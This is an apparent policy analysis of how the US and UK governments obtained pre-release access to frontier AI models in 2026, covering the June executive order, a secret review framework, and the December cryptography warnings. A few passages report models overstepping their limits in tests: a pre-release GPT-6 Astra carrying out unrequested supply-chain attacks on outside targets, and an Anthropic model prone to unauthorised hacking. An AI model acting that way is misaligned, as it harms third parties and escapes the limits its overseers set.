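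In Politico's report, an unnamed senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners abroad, because "they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, it seems to have gone unnoticed in Britain for some time, since Narayan, the AI minister, still said in August that the institute's access extended to almost every Western frontier model. Both statements can be true if American testers always went first but usually finished early enough for the British to start before release.

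Who tests first matters a lot when time is short. Suppose a developer has a model ready 40 days before its release. If American agencies use the full 30 days that the June order allows them before other partners, the British have ten days left, or none if the model is ready only 30 days before release. The developer could delay the release for them, but it would lose sales.

Anthropic had already kept one model from UK AISI. It announced in September that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add others, including some abroad, as quickly as possible. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test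 latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic may have told the institute about the restriction but not the reason for it.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22, two days before Politico's report. If the institute had not seen them by then, it had missed the chance to find problems before release.

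The public dispute lasted less than three weeks. On October 12 Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to retain the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, the Telegraph, which first reported the change, credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles where ministers had met technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the earlier policy as one that "required White House approval". Politico, however, had reported a request, and accounts of that request do not indicate that the companies had a legal duty to comply.

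Narayan gave less evidence than the headlines implied. The only model he named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. In the published reports of his speech, he did not list the others or say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. British ministers had also never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is difficult to tell how much they had regained. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he would not promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that depended on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

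In the same speech he set up a task force to protect the British government's own systems. Two trials with frontier AI had already found more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems, and officials were trying to fix them faster. This work requires a capable model, but not necessarily the newest one.

Britain also wants common international rules, which would make its access to new models depend less on one minister's lobbying. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted a single set of global principles for developing frontier AI, and he intends to make them the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He will need American agreement, and President Trump has said he would resist attempts to restrain the technology.

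## The US early-access order of June 2026

Section 3 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, lets US agencies use a new model before anyone else outside the company that made it, if the company agrees. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a secret test for deciding which models qualify and a voluntary procedure for companies to hand them over.

### Which models are covered

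The procedure begins when a developer voluntarily asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmarking process and compare the result with a threshold. The director of the NSA makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon, which the order calls the Department of War.

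The order isn't entirely clear about what the director decides. The sentence granting the power follows one about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and someone else could judge whether a given model exceeds it. In practice, whoever controls a secret threshold probably also controls most of the decisions about individual models.

The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

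A company may find it hard to predict whether its model will be covered. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn how its model performed without learning the threshold. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, and in August companies were still trying to find out whether models in development were likely to be covered. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sounds more open, because it describes a benchmark against which companies may assess their own models.

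The number of test runs can matter as much as the threshold. The NSA's actual rule is secret, but suppose it covered any model that completed a simulated break-in in at least half of its attempts. A model with a long-run success rate of 40% would meet that threshold in 37% of tests with ten attempts, but in under 3% of tests with a hundred. Under this hypothetical rule, Mythos Preview would not have been covered after succeeding in three of ten attempts in the British institute's April test, but the newer version would have been covered after succeeding in six of ten in May.

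The order sets no deadline for an answer. It also has no rule on when a developer should return with an improved version of a model that fell below the threshold.

### Thirty days before partner access

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the order. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model).

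Many summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a programme for sharing models before companies release them to the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, writes of 30 days to assess models "before they are released", which most readers will take to mean public release. The White House's fact sheet omits the 30 days. Hayes and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on AI, describe the 30-day period correctly.

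Take an invented developer that wants to give its partners a model on October 1 and the public on December 1.

| Date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Nothing; asking is voluntary |
| August 24 | Officials reply that it is | No deadline for the reply |
| September 1 | Government access begins | At most 30 days before partner access |
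| September | The developer and officials choose partners | Joint choice, but no timetable |
| October 1 | Partner access begins | Nothing; the developer picks the date |
| December 1 | Public release | Nothing |

Officials get the model 13 weeks before the public does. A reader of only the loose summaries would expect officials to get it on November 1, a month after the partners started using it.

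The order has no procedure for extending the period. If the NSA discovers on September 28 that the model can do something alarming, it can ask the developer to wait, but under the order the developer still decides whether to go ahead on October 1. The order also doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage, because the period is counted only from release to partners. Counting from public release would be sensible in that case.

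Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days. The wait costs a company a month of sales to its partners if its model was ready on September 1, but nothing if the company would have spent September on its own safety tests anyway.

### Choosing the trusted partners

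Under the order, the developer and the government select the partners together to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no selection criteria, no limit on the number of partners, and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two sides. A bank that they turn down could not use the order to challenge the decision in court, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

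Early access has commercial value as well as security value. Hayes and colleagues call the undefined criteria a significant competitive matter, especially for businesses that set themselves apart by adopting new technology early. If one of two rival payment companies gets a model in October and the other in December, the first has a two-month head start on cleaning up its code and can mention this to customers. Officials who help choose thirty companies to receive a model that their competitors can't have are picking winners to a small degree, even if their reasons are good, although the White House insists in its fact sheet that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

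The government may have a stronger role in practice than the order's text suggests, if CNBC's unnamed sources are right that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval to add partners.

A different part of the order required CISA to issue guidance by July 2 to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Officials had another month to settle which models were covered, so there may have been none to request at first. The order's only funding measure is a search for existing federal grants that could go towards AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities.

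### The Treasury's lead role and the missing regulators

Three departments lead the work on benchmarking and early access: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported that the Treasury's role surprised people when it appeared in a draft, because CISA and NIST normally handle safety reviews.

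Bessent's April warning to the bank chiefs is probably the explanation. The Associated Press report *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) links the push for vetting to worry in the banking industry and elsewhere. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, calls the order a win for Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Both had wanted the government to give security more weight when it evaluates models.

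Even so, the order does not list the Treasury among those the NSA director consults about the threshold. The Treasury, the department closest to the banks, helps design the process but has no guaranteed say in which models go through it.

The order does not mention the Federal Reserve or the regulators of energy, water or health care, although it does mention utilities and hospitals. The three lead departments may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they can bring in the Fed or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission but don't have to. The confidentiality conditions could make this harder. For example, a Treasury official who watched a model break into a copy of widely used banking software might need the developer's permission before telling the Fed's bank examiners about it. In mid-July the Fed was still asking for access to new models.

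### How 90 days became 30

The White House had planned to hold a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21. Companies began to receive details only on the Tuesday night, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, describes voluntary government access up to 90 days before a model's "wider release". (SiliconANGLE (2026) has "at least 90 days", but Gizmodo had the text.)

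Trump cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Reports agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, played a large part in it. Officials had taken him through the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. On the Wednesday night he began to worry that a voluntary review might become compulsory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. The next morning he phoned the president without warning White House staff, according to Politico's account in The Straits Times, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

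The Washington Post also reported calls from Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied this, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards. The Post relied on unnamed sources, so Sacks's part in the cancellation is better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

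Sacks had argued more broadly on his podcast earlier that month that government approval before release solved "a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping models as powerful as Mythos from the public. He accepted that better defences were needed against such models. Companies were withholding them in May, but this would last only if every company that reached the same level made the same choice, and at least one of them was bound to be under more commercial pressure than Anthropic.

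OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut its 90-day period to 14 days. Vendors and maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a 14-day period would have ended about when the first patches were ready, leaving no time to install them.

Trump signed the order on June 2, this time in private, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order shortened the draft's early-access period from 90 days to 30. No public account explains how the White House settled on 30 days, which is between the draft's 90 and what some companies wanted. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concludes that the order kept the draft's main structure, including classified review.

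*Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media site NewsBusters, quotes Sacks praising the signed order for expressly forbidding a new licensing regime. But the draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so that can't explain why he came to support the order. The shorter period is the only important concession that the public accounts identify.

The cut may also be smaller than it looks, because the two periods may not end at the same point. In the example above, the government receives the model on September 1 under the signed order. If "wider release" in the draft meant public release, the government would have received the model on September 2, 90 days before December 1. If it meant release to partners, the government would have received the model on July 3, two months earlier than under the signed order.

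### The August framework

The order told the three departments to design the voluntary procedure with AI developers. In July, Cairncross's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been completed by the deadline.

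The next day the White House went through the framework with companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three of the four had commented on the draft, so the details they had not seen were presumably those of the final version. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting, which also included Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, a reposted press article, also lists Microsoft as a participant. The White House hasn't published a list of participants, and no account makes clear whether anyone signed anything.

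Everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people, who describe a framework for models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, which can last up to 30 days. Developers are supposed to submit a version as close to launch as possible, so officials learn more about the product partners will use, but there is less time to change it.

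If these accounts are right, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. The order's definition depends on what a model can do and makes no exception for them. Nolan points out that the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are open-weight. Their developers were unlikely to volunteer them for American review anyway, so the omission matters more for American companies that publish their weights. These companies avoid a possible month's delay, but customers might prefer a closed model that they see as government-approved.

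The framework also reportedly keeps submitted models in high-security environments that log access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which earlier proposals had mostly ignored. It could equally mean government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has a model, and a company would struggle to fix problems found in the review if its own engineers couldn't access the model.

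### Why the framework is still secret

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. The official who spoke to Axios said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but gave little reason for withholding the framework. There could be good grounds for withholding some parts, such as how the government protects the models it borrows. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing the definition of "state-of-the-art" or the length of a review.

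The secrecy is a problem for companies that were not at the meeting, which, Semafor pointed out, might have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen. A start-up with a strong coding model can't tell from public sources whether its model might qualify, how long a review would delay it or what the government would do with the results.

Critics who usually disagree about regulation had the same complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes almost the same charge in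 its title. Sacks had worried in May that the system would become compulsory in practice, and by August some of his usual opponents thought it had. Without the text, neither side can show what happens to a developer that declines.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. CBS News (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the framework remained unpublished. It was still not public on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The September dispute over the British institute's access had made that question urgent.

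No evidence has emerged that the White House had published the framework by early December. On December 3 it released details of a meeting with AI companies, but these concerned a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. In this one-page agreement, six companies promised to control and audit their own models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they accepted, such as December 31 for hiring an external auditor. An auditor working for the developer may catch problems early, but the accord as described does not give the Treasury or CISA access to any model.

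### CAISSI's reduced role

The order gives little role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The text does not name it, and its parent body, NIST, is only one of those the lead departments consult. Some officials complained that a new group would duplicate the centre's work, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

The same story, again citing unnamed people, reported that Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. White House officials had also made the centre take down the announcement of its May agreements with three more developers, though testing continued internally. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

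If the halt was meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. That month Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described publication as halted. The halt may not have been total, since news of the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 became public.

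The joint American and British test results of late 2024 were public. If the centre publishes nothing and the NSA's benchmark is secret, bank supervisors and utility regulators lose more than the security agencies, which have the classified results. A Fed examiner who wants to check a developer's claims would have to find someone with a clearance who is allowed to talk, or wait for the British to publish results.

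The centre is also short of money and leaders. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, becoming the third leader to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

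Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it could use. A regulator relying on the centre's findings would still want to know whether anyone had edited them.

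The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead cited Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

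## Releases from June to December 2026

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the early-access order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Officials finished the order's voluntary framework in August, too late for either release to follow it, but the government intervened in both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out in September, after the framework was finished.

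"Unknown" in the table marks a gap in the evidence. There may still have been contact that nobody has described in public.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who in government knew before public release | Unknown | ONCD and the White House science office | UK AISI; US bodies unknown | UK AISI; US bodies unknown |
| Notice before partner access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
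| Notice before public release | Unknown | At least 15 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model, or an account of it | Unknown | A "preview", which could mean either | The model (UK AISI) | The model (UK AISI) |
| What officials asked for | After launch, export controls | Partners first, approved one by one | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the developer did | Took the models offline and negotiated | Agreed to a preview, then released the model publicly | Began with selected organisations | Began with selected users |
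| Treasury, central bank or infrastructure body named | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June 26, Mythos and its consumer counterpart, Fable, were both offline, and Anthropic was negotiating with the administration over how to bring them back. Mueller attributes the suspension to export controls that the Commerce Department imposed because of national security concerns, not to a fault Anthropic discovered after launch. The controls are probably the directive that RUSI dates to June 12, three days after the system card.

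The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* instead attributes the controls to the State Department. Commerce is more likely to be responsible for controls on a consumer chatbot, because it controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses, while State deals mainly with arms.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's country. The block on foreign nationals that Bloomberg described fits this principle. Anthropic could hardly check the nationality of every subscriber within days, so switching Fable 5 off for everyone, including Americans, was probably the only quick way to comply. Mythos had far fewer users, but they worked at banks and software companies that employ engineers from all over the world.

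Neither account identifies the ability that alarmed officials or makes clear whether Anthropic had briefed them before June 9. Either they were briefed, let the launch go ahead and changed their minds within days, or they first saw the consumer model when everyone else did. Officials briefed in May could have objected before the release, when acting on the objection would not have disrupted users.

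The suspension may also have slowed repairs. Mueller refers only to "Mythos", which could mean Mythos 5, the older Mythos Preview or both. If Preview also went offline, the 150 or so organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June lost their main tool for finding flaws almost as soon as they got it. The consumer line was back by September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac. The terms on which the government relented are unclear.

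On June 22, while the models were offline, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry was prepared for and to transform attackers' abilities within months, according to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The warning was a general alert like the one American bank chiefs had received in April, but it was available to every bank and utility.

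### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

Two days after that warning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

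Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. That is true in a narrow sense. The White House had earlier asked Anthropic not to distribute Mythos Preview more widely, but partners already had the model, and the controls on Fable 5 came after its launch.

Whatever legal force the request had, OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, according to Combs (2026) in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. A preview could be an account that officials can use themselves or a demonstration by OpenAI's engineers, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to check the company's claims.

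OpenAI released the model to the public 15 days after Altman spoke to his staff. Officials must have known about it before then, since they had already talked to the company and made their request, but there is no date for the first conversation. If operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 43 days, they get through only about a fifth of them in 15 days.

Neither of the two offices supervises a bank or a power company. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen staff and a large mandate, and had recently lost some of its AI specialists. An office of that size could judge whether a company on OpenAI's list looked trustworthy. Unless it asked the agencies that know each sector, it would find it much harder to notice which companies were missing, such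 as a supplier whose software runs in half the country's water-treatment plants. No account of the request mentions the Treasury, the Fed or CISA.

In June, the administration also issued a national security directive requiring defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, Defense One reported. Combined with delays for everyone else, this amounts to early access for the government.

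### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of the framework, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI used the framework. According to Defense One, official comments as of August had not established that the voluntary programme was fully running or that companies had begun to provide models through it. OpenAI would have had time to take part, since the White House went through the framework with companies on August 4 and OpenAI began to release Astra 30 days later, on September 3. But the timing is weak evidence that it did, because OpenAI had its own reasons to wait.

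OpenAI gave its main warning in public. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the level above "High" on its own scale of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company gave Astra that rating on September 1, the first for any of its models. Two days later OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add ordinary subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

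A regulator who read the news on August 7 had 27 days' notice before the first outside customers got access to Astra, which is close to the maximum in the June order. But a bank supervisor could not learn from the news which software Astra could break into or how often it succeeded.

The Next Web reported on September 28 that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. A supply-chain attack tampers with a supplier's software so that victims install the altered version. The figure for a GPT-5.6 model was 6.3%. Banks depend heavily on a few suppliers, so their supervisors would have wanted this result before September 3. If they relied on the public report, they got it 25 days after that date.

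On August 31, three days before the release, the Financial Stability Board published Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20, which describes cyber risk from frontier AI as the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey wanted financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. Somebody may have told him about Astra privately, but he could have written the letter without that. OpenAI had made its announcement more than three weeks earlier, and models at several companies had recently attacked outsiders' systems during tests.

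Google held its model back more firmly. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on September 30 Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, keeping it from the public for the time being. UK AISI was testing the model by October 12, when Britain's AI minister mentioned it in a speech. This was before public release, but possibly after the restricted group had started using the model. It is unknown which American officials had heard about Argon, or whether any of them asked for the restriction.

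### The cryptography findings of December 2

On December 2, ONCD, the NSA and CISA issued the next warning, a joint statement on what the latest American models can do to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The warning was about discoveries that developers had made, partly with unreleased models. Payment systems rely on cryptography to encrypt a bank's payment instructions so that nobody can read them in transit, and to sign them digitally so that the receiving bank can tell they are genuine.

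American developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, according to a summary by The Paypers (2026), a payments trade publication. The agencies, which did not name the affected systems, assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But they expected such abilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, and wanted industry and government to upgrade before then.

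The NSA sounded more alarmed in its own notice the same day, which describes "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two texts conflict less than they seem to, though The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), a Reuters report, treats them as mixed messages. The NSA's sentence, as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, adds the new discoveries to the older worry about quantum computers. The agency was also writing for people who run national security systems, where some secrets must be kept for decades. It told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

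Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. A large one could break RSA, a common form of encryption that relies on how hard it is to work out which two prime numbers someone multiplied together. Existing machines are too small to do this, but NIST has issued replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, and the agencies advised moving to them more quickly.

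Operators therefore have a better remedy here than against a model that is good at finding software flaws, because they can replace the weak cryptography, though this takes years. In June Trump signed a separate order on cryptography. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031, depending on the use, for moving the government's most valuable systems. Thirty days' notice makes little difference to a programme of that length. Operators most need to know which of their systems to move first, and the statement left that out.

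Some of the harm also could not be prevented by any notice. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they can't read yet, hoping to decrypt it later, and a bank cannot get back what a spy has already copied. But a bank can protect itself against forged signatures by changing its signature system before the attack becomes practical. Forgery is probably the greater danger for a payment system, because a forged payment instruction can move money immediately and most genuine ones are of little interest to a thief after ten years.

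### What the developers had found

The companies have not described the discoveries behind the warning. The weekend before, rumours spread that an American lab had broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA encryption that banks commonly use. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from a few people, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA was not affected. Neither company answered Reuters' questions.

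These flaws are separate from the findings in the papers that Anthropic published on November 30, which the Financial Times says did not prompt the NSA's warning. The papers are about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems faster, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. As a simplified example, suppose an old method takes *n*³ steps for a key of size *n* and a new one takes 1,000 × *n*². The new method is faster only when *n* is above 1,000. If real keys have a size of 500, it takes twice as many steps as the old one.

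In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available. But the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both use. Two days later, Anthropic joined seven other companies in urging everyone to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. The advice is reasonable because the old systems have a known weakness, while the new ones only might have one. A bank that follows it should still build its systems so that it can change the algorithm again without starting over.

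The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) places the request weeks before the rumours. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that OpenAI is said to have already closed off this research inside the company, and that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and kept the results secret. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied the request.

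Anthropic published its lattice papers after the reported request. It may have finished them before the request, or the NSA may not have objected to theoretical results without practical use. The company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers, so at least these findings did not stay within a small team.

If the report is accurate, the NSA was trying to influence what the companies studied, long before a release, which is earlier than any intervention in the table. It has an obvious interest in doing so, because a method for breaking codes is useful for spying until others learn of it. The NSA might therefore sometimes prefer that a bank not learn of a weakness the bank would want to know about as soon as possible.

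### Whether central banks heard beforehand

Technology companies heard before the public. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but that he could not give all the details. He did not say whether the government or the developers gave the briefing. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft but no banks, published the same text late that night, so they must have agreed on it beforehand. These companies write or run much of the software that has to change, so it made sense to tell them early, as Kaminsky told the DNS vendors in 2008.

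There is no proof that any central bank received a similar briefing. The Bank of England is the most likely to have received one. Clancy (2026) reported on November 30, in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, that the Bank had urged British firms at an industry roundtable to act quickly on quantum security. On December 1, Britain's financial watchdog warned banks to make contingency plans to protect their encryption from advances in AI, according to CNA's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warns*. On December 2, the day of the American statements, the Bank told lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

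Private briefings are possible, and perhaps likelier than not for the last two warnings, but neither the Bank nor the watchdog needed one to say what it said. Three warnings so close together do suggest that the people behind them knew something was coming. The roundtable is the most interesting of the three because it came before both the American statements and Anthropic's papers. But the Bank had been working on the subject for much longer. A group of G7 cyber experts had published a plan for the financial sector's transition in January. FedScoop's *New Treasury task force will help financial sector prepare for quantum transition* describes the group as a collaboration between the US Treasury and the Bank of England. By December 1, anyone could also have read the rumours and the lattice papers.

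Other authorities seem not to have been briefed. Germany's cyber agency spent part of that weekend examining the claim about RSA, which suggests that nobody had told it what the laboratories had actually found. On December 3, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, cited a survey of banks' preparations and advised them to plan their move in advance, which appears to have been routine work. There is no public evidence that the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank knew.

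In August, the US Treasury set up a Quantum-Readiness Task Force with banks, operators of financial infrastructure and technology suppliers, partly to make it easier to switch algorithms. The task force could have passed a warning to the right people within a day, but it is not known whether it did. The Treasury did not sign the December statement.

The statement names financial services as a critical sector, alongside technology, communications, energy and health care. The administration promised to substantially increase its contact with companies in these sectors, individually and as a group, and to ensure that infrastructure operators had the information they needed to upgrade. This suggests that most of them did not have it yet. The Paypers points out that the agencies gave no timetable or technical requirements, so a bank's head of security who read the statement on December 2 learned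 very little from it except that the matter was urgent.

Financial authorities had a reason to want advance notice even without technical details. On December 3 bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years, and shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13%. Prince deleted at least one of his more alarming posts and then wrote that "we're not doomed". A central bank warned of a vague and frightening announcement can prepare an answer for worried banks and, if necessary, get ready to lend. Without notice, it has to work out what has happened at the same time as traders do.

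Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, also said that day that it is hard for an international body to give banks a common message, because governments treat codebreaking as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. He said it was not clear how regulators would get the tools they needed, and doubted that making banks hold more capital was the right answer. More capital helps a bank survive losses but does not help it detect forged payments.

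### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, the day of the lattice papers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks, until about January 11, or longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He gave two reasons, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. The company had also limited employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring, because without better safeguards the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

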